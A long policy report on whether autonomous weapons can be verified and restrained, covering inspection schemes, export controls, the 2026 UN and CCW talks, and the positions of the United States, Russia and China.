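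Nuclear inspectors have also faced lookalike weapons, but they could use physics to tell them apart. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, which looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors distinguished the two with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts this case and points out that AI has no equivalent, because researchers who examine the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all other experts would accept.

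A move to autonomous weapons would also give rivals less warning than a move to nuclear weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make the material for a bomb. An army that has already written and tested autonomous targeting software could install it on its remotely piloted drones in an afternoon.

### Inspecting code, chips and airframes

Armies are unlikely to show a rival all of a drone's software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a way to reduce how much they would have to show. The army would open only the software that releases the weapons, and inspectors would assume that AI might be running anywhere else. They would then trace where the weapons software gets its orders. The drone would fail if orders could come from the secret software, and pass if they could come only from a human operator's console. All orders could go through a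 single checkpoint program short enough for an inspector to read.

Engineers did not design today's drones with a firing checkpoint that inspectors can verify, so armies would have to rebuild them. Any code that an army opens to inspectors could also help hackers. The checkpoint may still allow AI to suggest where to aim, as long as a person gives the order to fire. Inspectors could then confirm that the drone needs a human command, but not that the person does more than approve the software's suggestions.

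To catch later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the code, a short string of characters computed from it by a mathematical function. Mittelsteadt's example reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. On their next visit, the inspectors would compute the hash again and compare it with the one they kept. A device on the drone could also do this continuously and report the result.

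In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) warn that continuous monitoring could be dangerous in a crisis. If an army updated its software for innocent reasons just before a war, it might set off an alarm and convince its rival that it was cheating. A hash also covers only the drones and the code that the army declares. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reaches the similarly gloomy conclusion that limits on AI in nuclear forces would be very hard to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections.

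Inspectors could instead open the drone and look for specialised AI chips. Mittelsteadt expects this to work fairly well for large drones and vehicles, which must process a lot of data quickly, but small drones may manage with ordinary processors. Engineers might also build chips that automatically enforce agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers extending such chips from data centres to drones, but offers no solution yet for an army that swaps the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins.

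The easiest rule to check would apply to weapons regardless of their software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all armed small drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because it was hard to see which ones carried nuclear warheads. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed drones would be the best rule for verification, but thinks it is too late because too many armies now rely on them. Even this rule would be hard to enforce for the smallest drones, since soldiers can attach a grenade to a shop-bought camera drone.

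Limits on numbers have the same weakness. They worked for missiles in silos, which satellites could count. Ukraine's government says its factories made more than two million drones in 2024, and an army could hide thousands of them in one warehouse. Limits would be more practical for large drones that need runways and hangars.

### Checking the records after an attack

Altmann's own proposal is to check what a drone did instead of trying to prove what it can do. He and Mark Gubrud first set it out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A treaty would require an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and armies would keep records to prove that a person was in control.

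1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. Both compute hashes of their records at once. The station also sends its hash to the drone, which proves that the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
3. A treaty organisation collects the hashes, which contain no useful intelligence.
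4. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, either at random or because they looked suspicious, and asks for the full records. If these produce the same hashes, nobody has altered them.

A drone would be suspicious if it reacted faster than a person could, and so would a swarm if it split into more groups than the army had operators to control. The scheme would be cheap because armies already record most remote attacks.

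But a matching hash shows only that a record has not changed since it was hashed, and the record may have been inaccurate from the start. If the software chose the target and an operator approved it with little thought, the record might look much like that of a careful decision. A drone that the army never declared would leave no record. The scheme also requires a working link between drone and operator at the moment of attack. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that one of the main reasons armies want autonomy is to keep fighting when the enemy has cut that link.

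Altmann accepts that researchers still have to study how states might cheat, but he thinks a lack of political will is the larger obstacle. His scheme would help an honest government clear itself more than it would help inspectors catch a dishonest one. It would still have some value, because a government that refused to hand over its records would look guilty.

Without such records, investigators may be able to tell from wreckage what a drone could do, but not which mode it was in. A United Nations report on the war in Libya said that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in 2020. Turkey acknowledges that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously, but it is still unclear whether it did so in that attack.

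### What else inspectors would see

Rivals often cheat on arms agreements. They could in principle solve this by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack.

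In a simplified form that leaves out their allowance for future payoffs counting for less, the first requirement is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the state loses if the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment for cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

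Suppose the imaginary small state of Velia and its neighbour want to ban either nuclear material or autonomous weapons, and Velia would cheat at only one site.

| | Nuclear material | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of secret success (*λ*) | 10% | 50% |
| Gain from the weapon (*G*) | 50 | 16 |
| Cost of trying (*k*) | 1 | 0 |
| Loss if the deal collapses (*S*) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of detection needed (*τ*) | 33% | 60% |
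| Places where Velia could cheat | 4 civilian plants | 50 military bases |
| Places inspectors must visit | 2 | 30 |

Suppose the deal is worth 5 to the neighbour and a surprise attack is worth 2, but each military base its inspectors visit makes an attack worth 0.2 more. After 15 bases, an attack would be worth as much as the deal, so Velia cannot safely admit inspectors to the 30 bases they would need to see. Visits to civilian plants reveal much less about Velia's defences, so the nuclear deal can work.

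The model probably makes an autonomous weapons deal look easier than it would be. It assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a secret effort succeeds. That is reasonable for a state that tests a nuclear bomb or wants to frighten its enemies with one, but an army could install new software without telling anyone. If success also stayed hidden, the required chance of detection in the example would rise to 80 percent, or 40 bases.

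Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The interwar case is closest to drones. The powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could check whether it had. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

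The INF Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them in its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on much narrower access. At one Soviet plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint takes the same approach, but unlike a missile's type, a weapon's autonomy could be changed after the check.

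An independent agency could also inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying, as Altmann wants. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly on compliance and keep everything else secret. In Iraq, the CIA reportedly used UN inspection teams to spy on Saddam Hussein's regime, and Saddam obstructed visits mainly at his palaces and at the offices of the service that protected him.

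Governments may exaggerate these dangers. Altmann says that officials who opposed an agreement for other reasons have sometimes claimed that nobody could verify it. The level of certainty that governments demand is also a political choice. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three, but War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from science. In 1963 the two governments banned every kind of test except underground ones, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

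### Technologies that armies and shops both use

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended this theory in a 2023 article on dual-use technology. Because almost every military technology has civilian uses, they asked two more precise questions about each of 24 technologies. The first was how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second was how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspection would expose.

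| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with little difficulty over civilian rockets | Warships, aircraft, artillery: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" for arms control. The one notable treaty in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for verifying compliance. Military nuclear plants are also hard to tell from civilian ones, but they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West Germany feared that Soviet inspectors would learn its industrial secrets rather than how to defeat its army.

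Their best evidence comes from space, where the same two rivals faced a changing technology. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, armed forces and many businesses used satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Relations between them worsened at the end of 1979, which complicates the comparison, but the talks had already stalled over how to classify the American space shuttle.

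The dead zone contains only five technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe did the classifying themselves. Armies also tend to place the most value on the technologies they use most widely, so some of these talks may have failed because nobody wanted to give up the weapons.

Drones were in the dead zone even before they could choose targets, and autonomy makes them harder to classify. Inspectors would have to tell autonomous military drones from civilian drones and from the remotely piloted military drones that the treaty allowed. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI in general to be too difficult to limit by treaty and suggest regulating how states use it. Under such rules, other states could respond only after a violation had caused harm.

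States sign agreements that they cannot check. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They worry that rules for military AI will, like the biological weapons treaty, rely on voluntary reports that nobody verifies.

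### Why chip controls miss small drones

The specialised chips used to train large AI models are a little like enriched uranium, because only a few firms can make them and companies use thousands of them in data centres that satellites can see. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on this kind of AI would be no harder than some of the problems nuclear arms control has already solved.

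In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including chips made abroad with American equipment. Lamberth and Scharre note that such controls can work even if a few chips get through, because a buyer needs so many. But the United States also wants the sales, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

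Chip controls do little to stop an autonomous drone, because running a trained model takes far less computing than training one. A program that recognises vehicles in video can have just a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with hundreds of billions in a large language model, and can run on a computer the size of a credit card. Once it is trained, an army can copy it onto a million drones for almost nothing, which is why *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes hardware as easier to govern than code or data.

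Progress in software also undermines any fixed limit on computing power. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, which amounts to a roughly 4,000-fold reduction. For such reasons, and because open models are easy to get, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicts that hardware controls will be insufficient to prevent misuse. The controls could still slow military uses that need large models, such as combining intelligence from many sources or planning a campaign.

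The V2U, a Russian attack drone, shows how hard it is to control the smaller chips. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that the drone could find and choose targets by itself, using a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia module of a type sold for robots. Western sanctions already banned such sales to Russia.

### Export controls on drones and their parts

The main agreement on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that seven governments started in 1987 and that now has 35 members. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, because these could deliver a nuclear weapon. Lamberth and Scharre count the regime among the informal agreements that have worked.

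The Missile Technology Control Regime has worked less well for drones. China never joined, and it sold armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that could not get them from the United States. American manufacturers complained that they were losing business. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as less sensitive, and in 2025 the second decided to review drone exports more like fighter aircraft exports. Gheorghe describes the same competition among nuclear suppliers, but nearly all the important ones belonged to their export control group.

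Even a strict regime of this kind would not cover most autonomous weapons, because its main limits are on range and payload. A drone that carries two kilograms for 20 km falls far below those limits, regardless of its software. If governments added autonomy to the rules, customs officers would have to judge autonomy from the hardware. The National Interest suggests that an armed drone with no receiver for an operator's commands is probably autonomous, but a manufacturer could add a receiver.

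Parts may be a better target for export controls. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors, batteries and cameras that other manufacturers use. In 2023 it restricted exports of some drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment, and banned sales of civilian drones for military use. Both sides in Ukraine kept using Chinese parts, though Ukrainian firms found that some took longer to get and cost more. China could probably do more than any other country to slow the spread of cheap drones. But it would have to restrict its own exporters, and other countries are already building factories to replace Chinese suppliers.

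### How far autonomous targeting has spread

In the more common kind of autonomy in Ukraine, a pilot picks a target on a screen and the drone's software steers the last part of the flight, even if the enemy jams the radio. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because a human chooses the target. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that combatants had used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

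Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets is thinner. Altmann says that armies may have used early models in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. Russia has used the KUB-BLA and reportedly the Lancet, two other attack drones that may be able to select targets. But according to The National Interest, analysts doubt the claims about the KUB-BLA, and the reports about the Lancet came from its manufacturer's parent company. The Ukrainian report on the V2U is more specific, though Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to the foreign parts in Russian weapons.

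Jamming creates a strong demand for autonomy, but armies also have other ways to counter it. Since 2024, both sides in Ukraine have flown many drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio signals cannot jam, so the pilot keeps control to the end of the flight. Cables limit a drone's range and can snag, so they reduce the need for autonomous targeting but do not remove it.

The capability has therefore spread beyond a few rich countries, but nobody outside the armies involved can say how often they use it, even though soldiers have filmed the war in Ukraine in great detail and each side has collected many of the other's drones. Treaty inspectors with less access would probably struggle to find out too.

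AI also helps armies choose targets for weapons that are not autonomous. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a press investigation that found the Pentagon's Maven system, made by Palantir, had probably relied on old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Maven proposes targets and officers approve them, so a rule requiring only a human decision before each attack would probably have allowed this one.

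## What the major powers have accepted and refused on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, 128 governments agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons. About 100 governments had wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia refused, so the conference left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

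### A forum where one objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. They have adopted five so far, including ones on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, the newest in 2003. Members decide by consensus, so in practice any of the 128 can block a decision. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so Russia could let the others write one and then stay out. It may prefer to block the talks because other governments could use a new legal standard to condemn Russian weapons even if Russia never signed.

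The members first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Two years later Switzerland (2021) complained on behalf of 16 countries, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, that the experts' latest results had "disappointed us deeply". In 2023 the members gave the experts three more years to work out what an instrument might contain. The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that the number of states supporting negotiations based on the experts' draft grew from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week in March 2026. According to a transcript published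 by the UN, the experts' chair told a later meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

In that report, the members agreed on a description of the weapons, which The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* called a first step towards treaty talks. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The United States and Russia had accepted a description but had not agreed to restrict the weapons.

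### The vote in New York

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, does not need consensus. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A resolution on the same subject received 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The United States had voted for a milder resolution in 2023.

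The vote overstates support for a treaty. An "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote yes without wanting any new law. The resolution also doesn't oblige the CCW to do anything.

### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with two proposals before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

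Russia held up the first day of talks with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, diplomats said in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

The Stop Killer Robots coalition had counted 98 supporters by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the coalition counts 130 supporters worldwide, with only about a dozen states opposed. The larger figure probably includes governments that do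 not belong to the CCW or did not speak that week.

The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Most other governments answered that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave up one part of Schialer's text after another over the final two days.

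| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
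| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold, who favours a treaty and relies partly on hallway talk, reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had not authorised agreement to negotiations of any kind. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, also said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

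Under the final document, the group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward and proof that progress is possible despite geopolitical tensions, but conceded that most states had wanted a binding instrument and that the main work still lay ahead (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Ziegler's summary, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), reports that campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

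Comparing the mandates since 2013 gives some support to the Swiss view.

| Year | What the members asked experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" that the technology raised |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts now have to produce a complete text for the first time. But Russia conceded very little on the verb, since it had already accepted "elaborate" in the 2021 mandate, quoted in GGE on LAWS (2022). The members must also reach consensus on the text and then on its legal force, so Washington and Moscow can each block a binding rule at least twice more. Some observers and former military officers therefore want to move the talks out of the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in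 2008. Those talks produced strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them.

### What Washington requires of itself

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order from 2012 that the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so an officer's decision to send an autonomous weapon into an area for a set time may count as enough judgment.

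The directive requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. They consider each weapon's testing, the risk that its operators will lose control of it, and whether soldiers could use it lawfully. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as a ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator watches. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

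The directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI and the Pentagon referred to it in a contract. But a defence secretary can rewrite it and only has to notify Congress within 30 days.

The Trump administration has put more weight on speed. Its 2025 *National Security Strategy* named autonomous systems among the technologies that will "decide the future of military power". Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, reads this as a vow to dominate the field. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials in a memo to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to using military AI. He wanted AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. The memo also created a board that can waive requirements not written into law. Directive 3000.09 is not a law, so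 the board could in principle waive parts of it.

Hegseth's memo also called for contracts that let the Pentagon use AI for any lawful purpose. This helped cause a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons until they were reliable enough not to hit civilians or friendly troops. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The administration's objection to a supplier adding its own restrictions is consistent with its resistance in Geneva to new restrictions from other governments.

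American diplomats opposed a treaty long before Trump returned to office. In a 2018 working paper, they argued that automated aiming could reduce civilian casualties, so a ban might lead to more deaths. In 2023, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose use could never comply with the laws of war. Those laws already forbid the use of such weapons, so the articles would have done little more than clarify existing law.

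### Russia's and China's definitions

Russia has argued in its working papers that lethal autonomous weapons barely exist yet. It defines them as fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A one-way attack drone such as Russia's V2U may not count under that definition, even if its software picks the target, because the drone is itself a munition.

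Russia accepts that humans should keep control of weapons but wants each state to decide how. It rejects "meaningful human control", the standard that the Red Cross and many governments favour, as vague and political. In 2019 it argued, much as the Americans had, that autonomous weapons might make fewer errors than human operators. In a 2024 paper, summarised by Jurist, it wanted the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In May 2023 a Russian diplomat, quoted by Hiebert, said that many delegations gave priority to human control but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

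China's position sounds much closer to the majority's. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed regulating "acceptable" autonomous weapons and banning "unacceptable" ones, which it defined as having five characteristics.

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that people did not expect.

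An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war.

The paper appears to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. Such a ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. A drone that hunts for tanks without an operator would be acceptable if it had a working off switch. China had taken a similar position in 2018, when it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but said the ban should not cover developing them.

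China was not among the five governments that voted against the October resolution, and Løvold reports no Chinese objection on the last night in Geneva. China can appear cooperative without giving up much, because the United States and Russia are blocking the treaty anyway. Meanwhile, its army is building the weapons. Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of Chinese military purchasing requests and found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

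The three governments have voted differently, but their positions overlap. All three accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and none has accepted a rule that would make it give up a weapon it is known to be developing.

### Declarations, summits and the laws of war

Outside the CCW, governments have made several political commitments on military AI. The table compares these commitments with the two sets of binding rules: the laws of war and the Pentagon's directive.

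| Commitment | Accepted by the US, Russia or China | Binding? | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | All three, though not every treaty | Yes | Each state reviews its own weapons | War crimes trials are possible but rare |
| Directive 3000.09 | US | On American officials only | The Pentagon | Internal discipline |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | All three | No | Nobody | Criticism |
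| Political declaration, 2023 | US | No | Nobody, though members meet to compare practice | Criticism |
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | US, China | No | Nobody | Criticism |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | US | No | Nobody | Criticism |
| Summit in Spain, 2026 | None | No | Nobody | Criticism |
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear use, 2024 | US, China | No | Nobody | No agreed response |

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Nearly 60 governments, not including Russia or China, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They commit to review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles what the Pentagon already required,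 so the United States had to change little.

The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Americans removed that passage before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI (REAIM), but support for the summits' documents has fallen. China and the United States both endorsed the statement from The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the "blueprint for action" in Seoul a year later. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a document meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign it. Since none of these documents is binding or provides for inspections, concerns about verification or giving up weapons can't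 explain the refusals. The United States and China seem to have become less willing to endorse restraint even in principle.

The laws of war are a stronger constraint on paper. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and may not launch an attack that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia and China are parties to that addition. The United States is not, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews are usually secret, so other governments cannot tell whether a state has done one honestly. If an autonomous drone kills civilians, a prosecutor would also have to show that a particular person acted with criminal intent or recklessness, which is hard when software selected the target.

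### Human control over nuclear launches

The clearest limit that two major powers have accepted concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and Russia did not join either statement.

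Biden and Xi gave up very little, since few leaders want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval. Their statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country can still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the recommendation.

Automation may still tempt a government that wants its threats to look more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public considered a scenario where Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear attack. Some read that a person would decide whether to launch, and others read that a machine would launch automatically if NATO intervened. Among the public, belief that Russia would carry out the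 threat was 13 percentage points higher in the automated version. The members of parliament did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, but they were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down.

These effects are moderate and the crisis was hypothetical. A real government would first have to convince its enemies that the machine existed. The Soviet Union came fairly close to building one. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, would have passed launch authority to a junior officer if an attack cut off the leadership, so a person would still have made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to turn the informal American and Chinese understanding into a binding ban and write it into their own laws, though they admit that checking compliance might be impossible.

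## Whether guarantees, threats and great-power bargains could restrain autonomous weapons

The United States, Russia and China all want autonomous weapons, but that alone does not rule out a bargain to keep them from other countries. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them and no intention of giving them up. They drafted the NPT because each thought nuclear weapons would be more dangerous if other countries had them, above all West Germany, and because each could restrain its own allies.

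*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) calls groups such as the Missile Technology Control Regime "security cartels", whose members keep a weapon and agree not to spread it. Joining one is easier than accepting a ban, because members give up only some exports. But such groups can at best slow a weapon's spread, and how much depends on how hard it is for outsiders to build the weapon themselves.

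### What the great powers might want to keep from others

Small drones that hunt people are one candidate for great-power limits, especially in the hands of armed groups. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that drones and automation help weaker forces most. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Any great power that sends ships and troops near smaller countries has reason to dislike the spread of such weapons, much as the superpowers disliked the prospect of small nuclear states. Zachary Kallenborn, writing in The National Interest, compares the risks of massed anti-personnel swarms to those of weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the United States should consider binding limits on its own swarms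 as well.

Rulers have tried before to suppress weapons that helped the weak. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians. A plausible reason, according to Scharre and Lamberth, is that a peasant with a little training could use one to kill an armoured knight. The ban failed because no king wanted to face crossbows without having any. Japan had more success with guns. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them salaries and approved almost no orders except its own. Guns then mattered little in Japan until American warships arrived in 1853. The Tokugawa government controlled every gunsmith and faced no immediate foreign threat. Today's great powers are rivals, and dozens of countries make drones, so their position is closer to that of the medieval kings.

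The great powers also lack a reason to collude, as the example of Harrow and Ostrand, the imaginary rival powers, shows. Suppose their allies now want autonomous drones instead of bombs. Each protector still gains 3 units by arming its ally and loses 1 by holding it back. But an ally with drones still needs its protector, so the protector loses nothing from reduced control, compared with up to 3 units for bombs. The other ally's drones also do only 2 units of harm, rather than 5. Each power therefore ends up with 1 if both let their allies arm, and −1 if both hold them back.

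Drones held by a group that might attack either power would change these numbers. But the great powers rarely agree on which groups threaten them both. In 1977 Moscow told Washington about South Africa's nuclear test site because both wanted to stop the test. Today Moscow seems very unlikely to report a shipment of targeting software bound for the Houthis, who have spent years attacking ships and American forces.

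Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do see a shared interest like that of 1968, but in restricting more powerful AI. They want the great powers to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, which could use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is one of the most ambitious attempts to apply nuclear strategy to AI, but it contains no plan to stop the spread of drones. They call mass-producing drones a "near-inevitable step" for any state that wants to defend itself, and recommend that governments secure their own supply. Scharre also worries more about AI and biological weapons than about autonomous weapons or swarms, which he said are "not really the scary stuff".

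Autonomy in nuclear launch is a better candidate for restraint, because a machine's mistake in one country could kill people in all the others. Scharre calls human control over nuclear use "a really low bar" and wants Russia, Britain and France to join the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in 2024. He admits that nobody has a good way to verify compliance, but he thinks the United States would comply whatever others did, because automating a launch would be unwise. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States would not want even if other countries had secret programmes, because a disease could spread back to the attacker.

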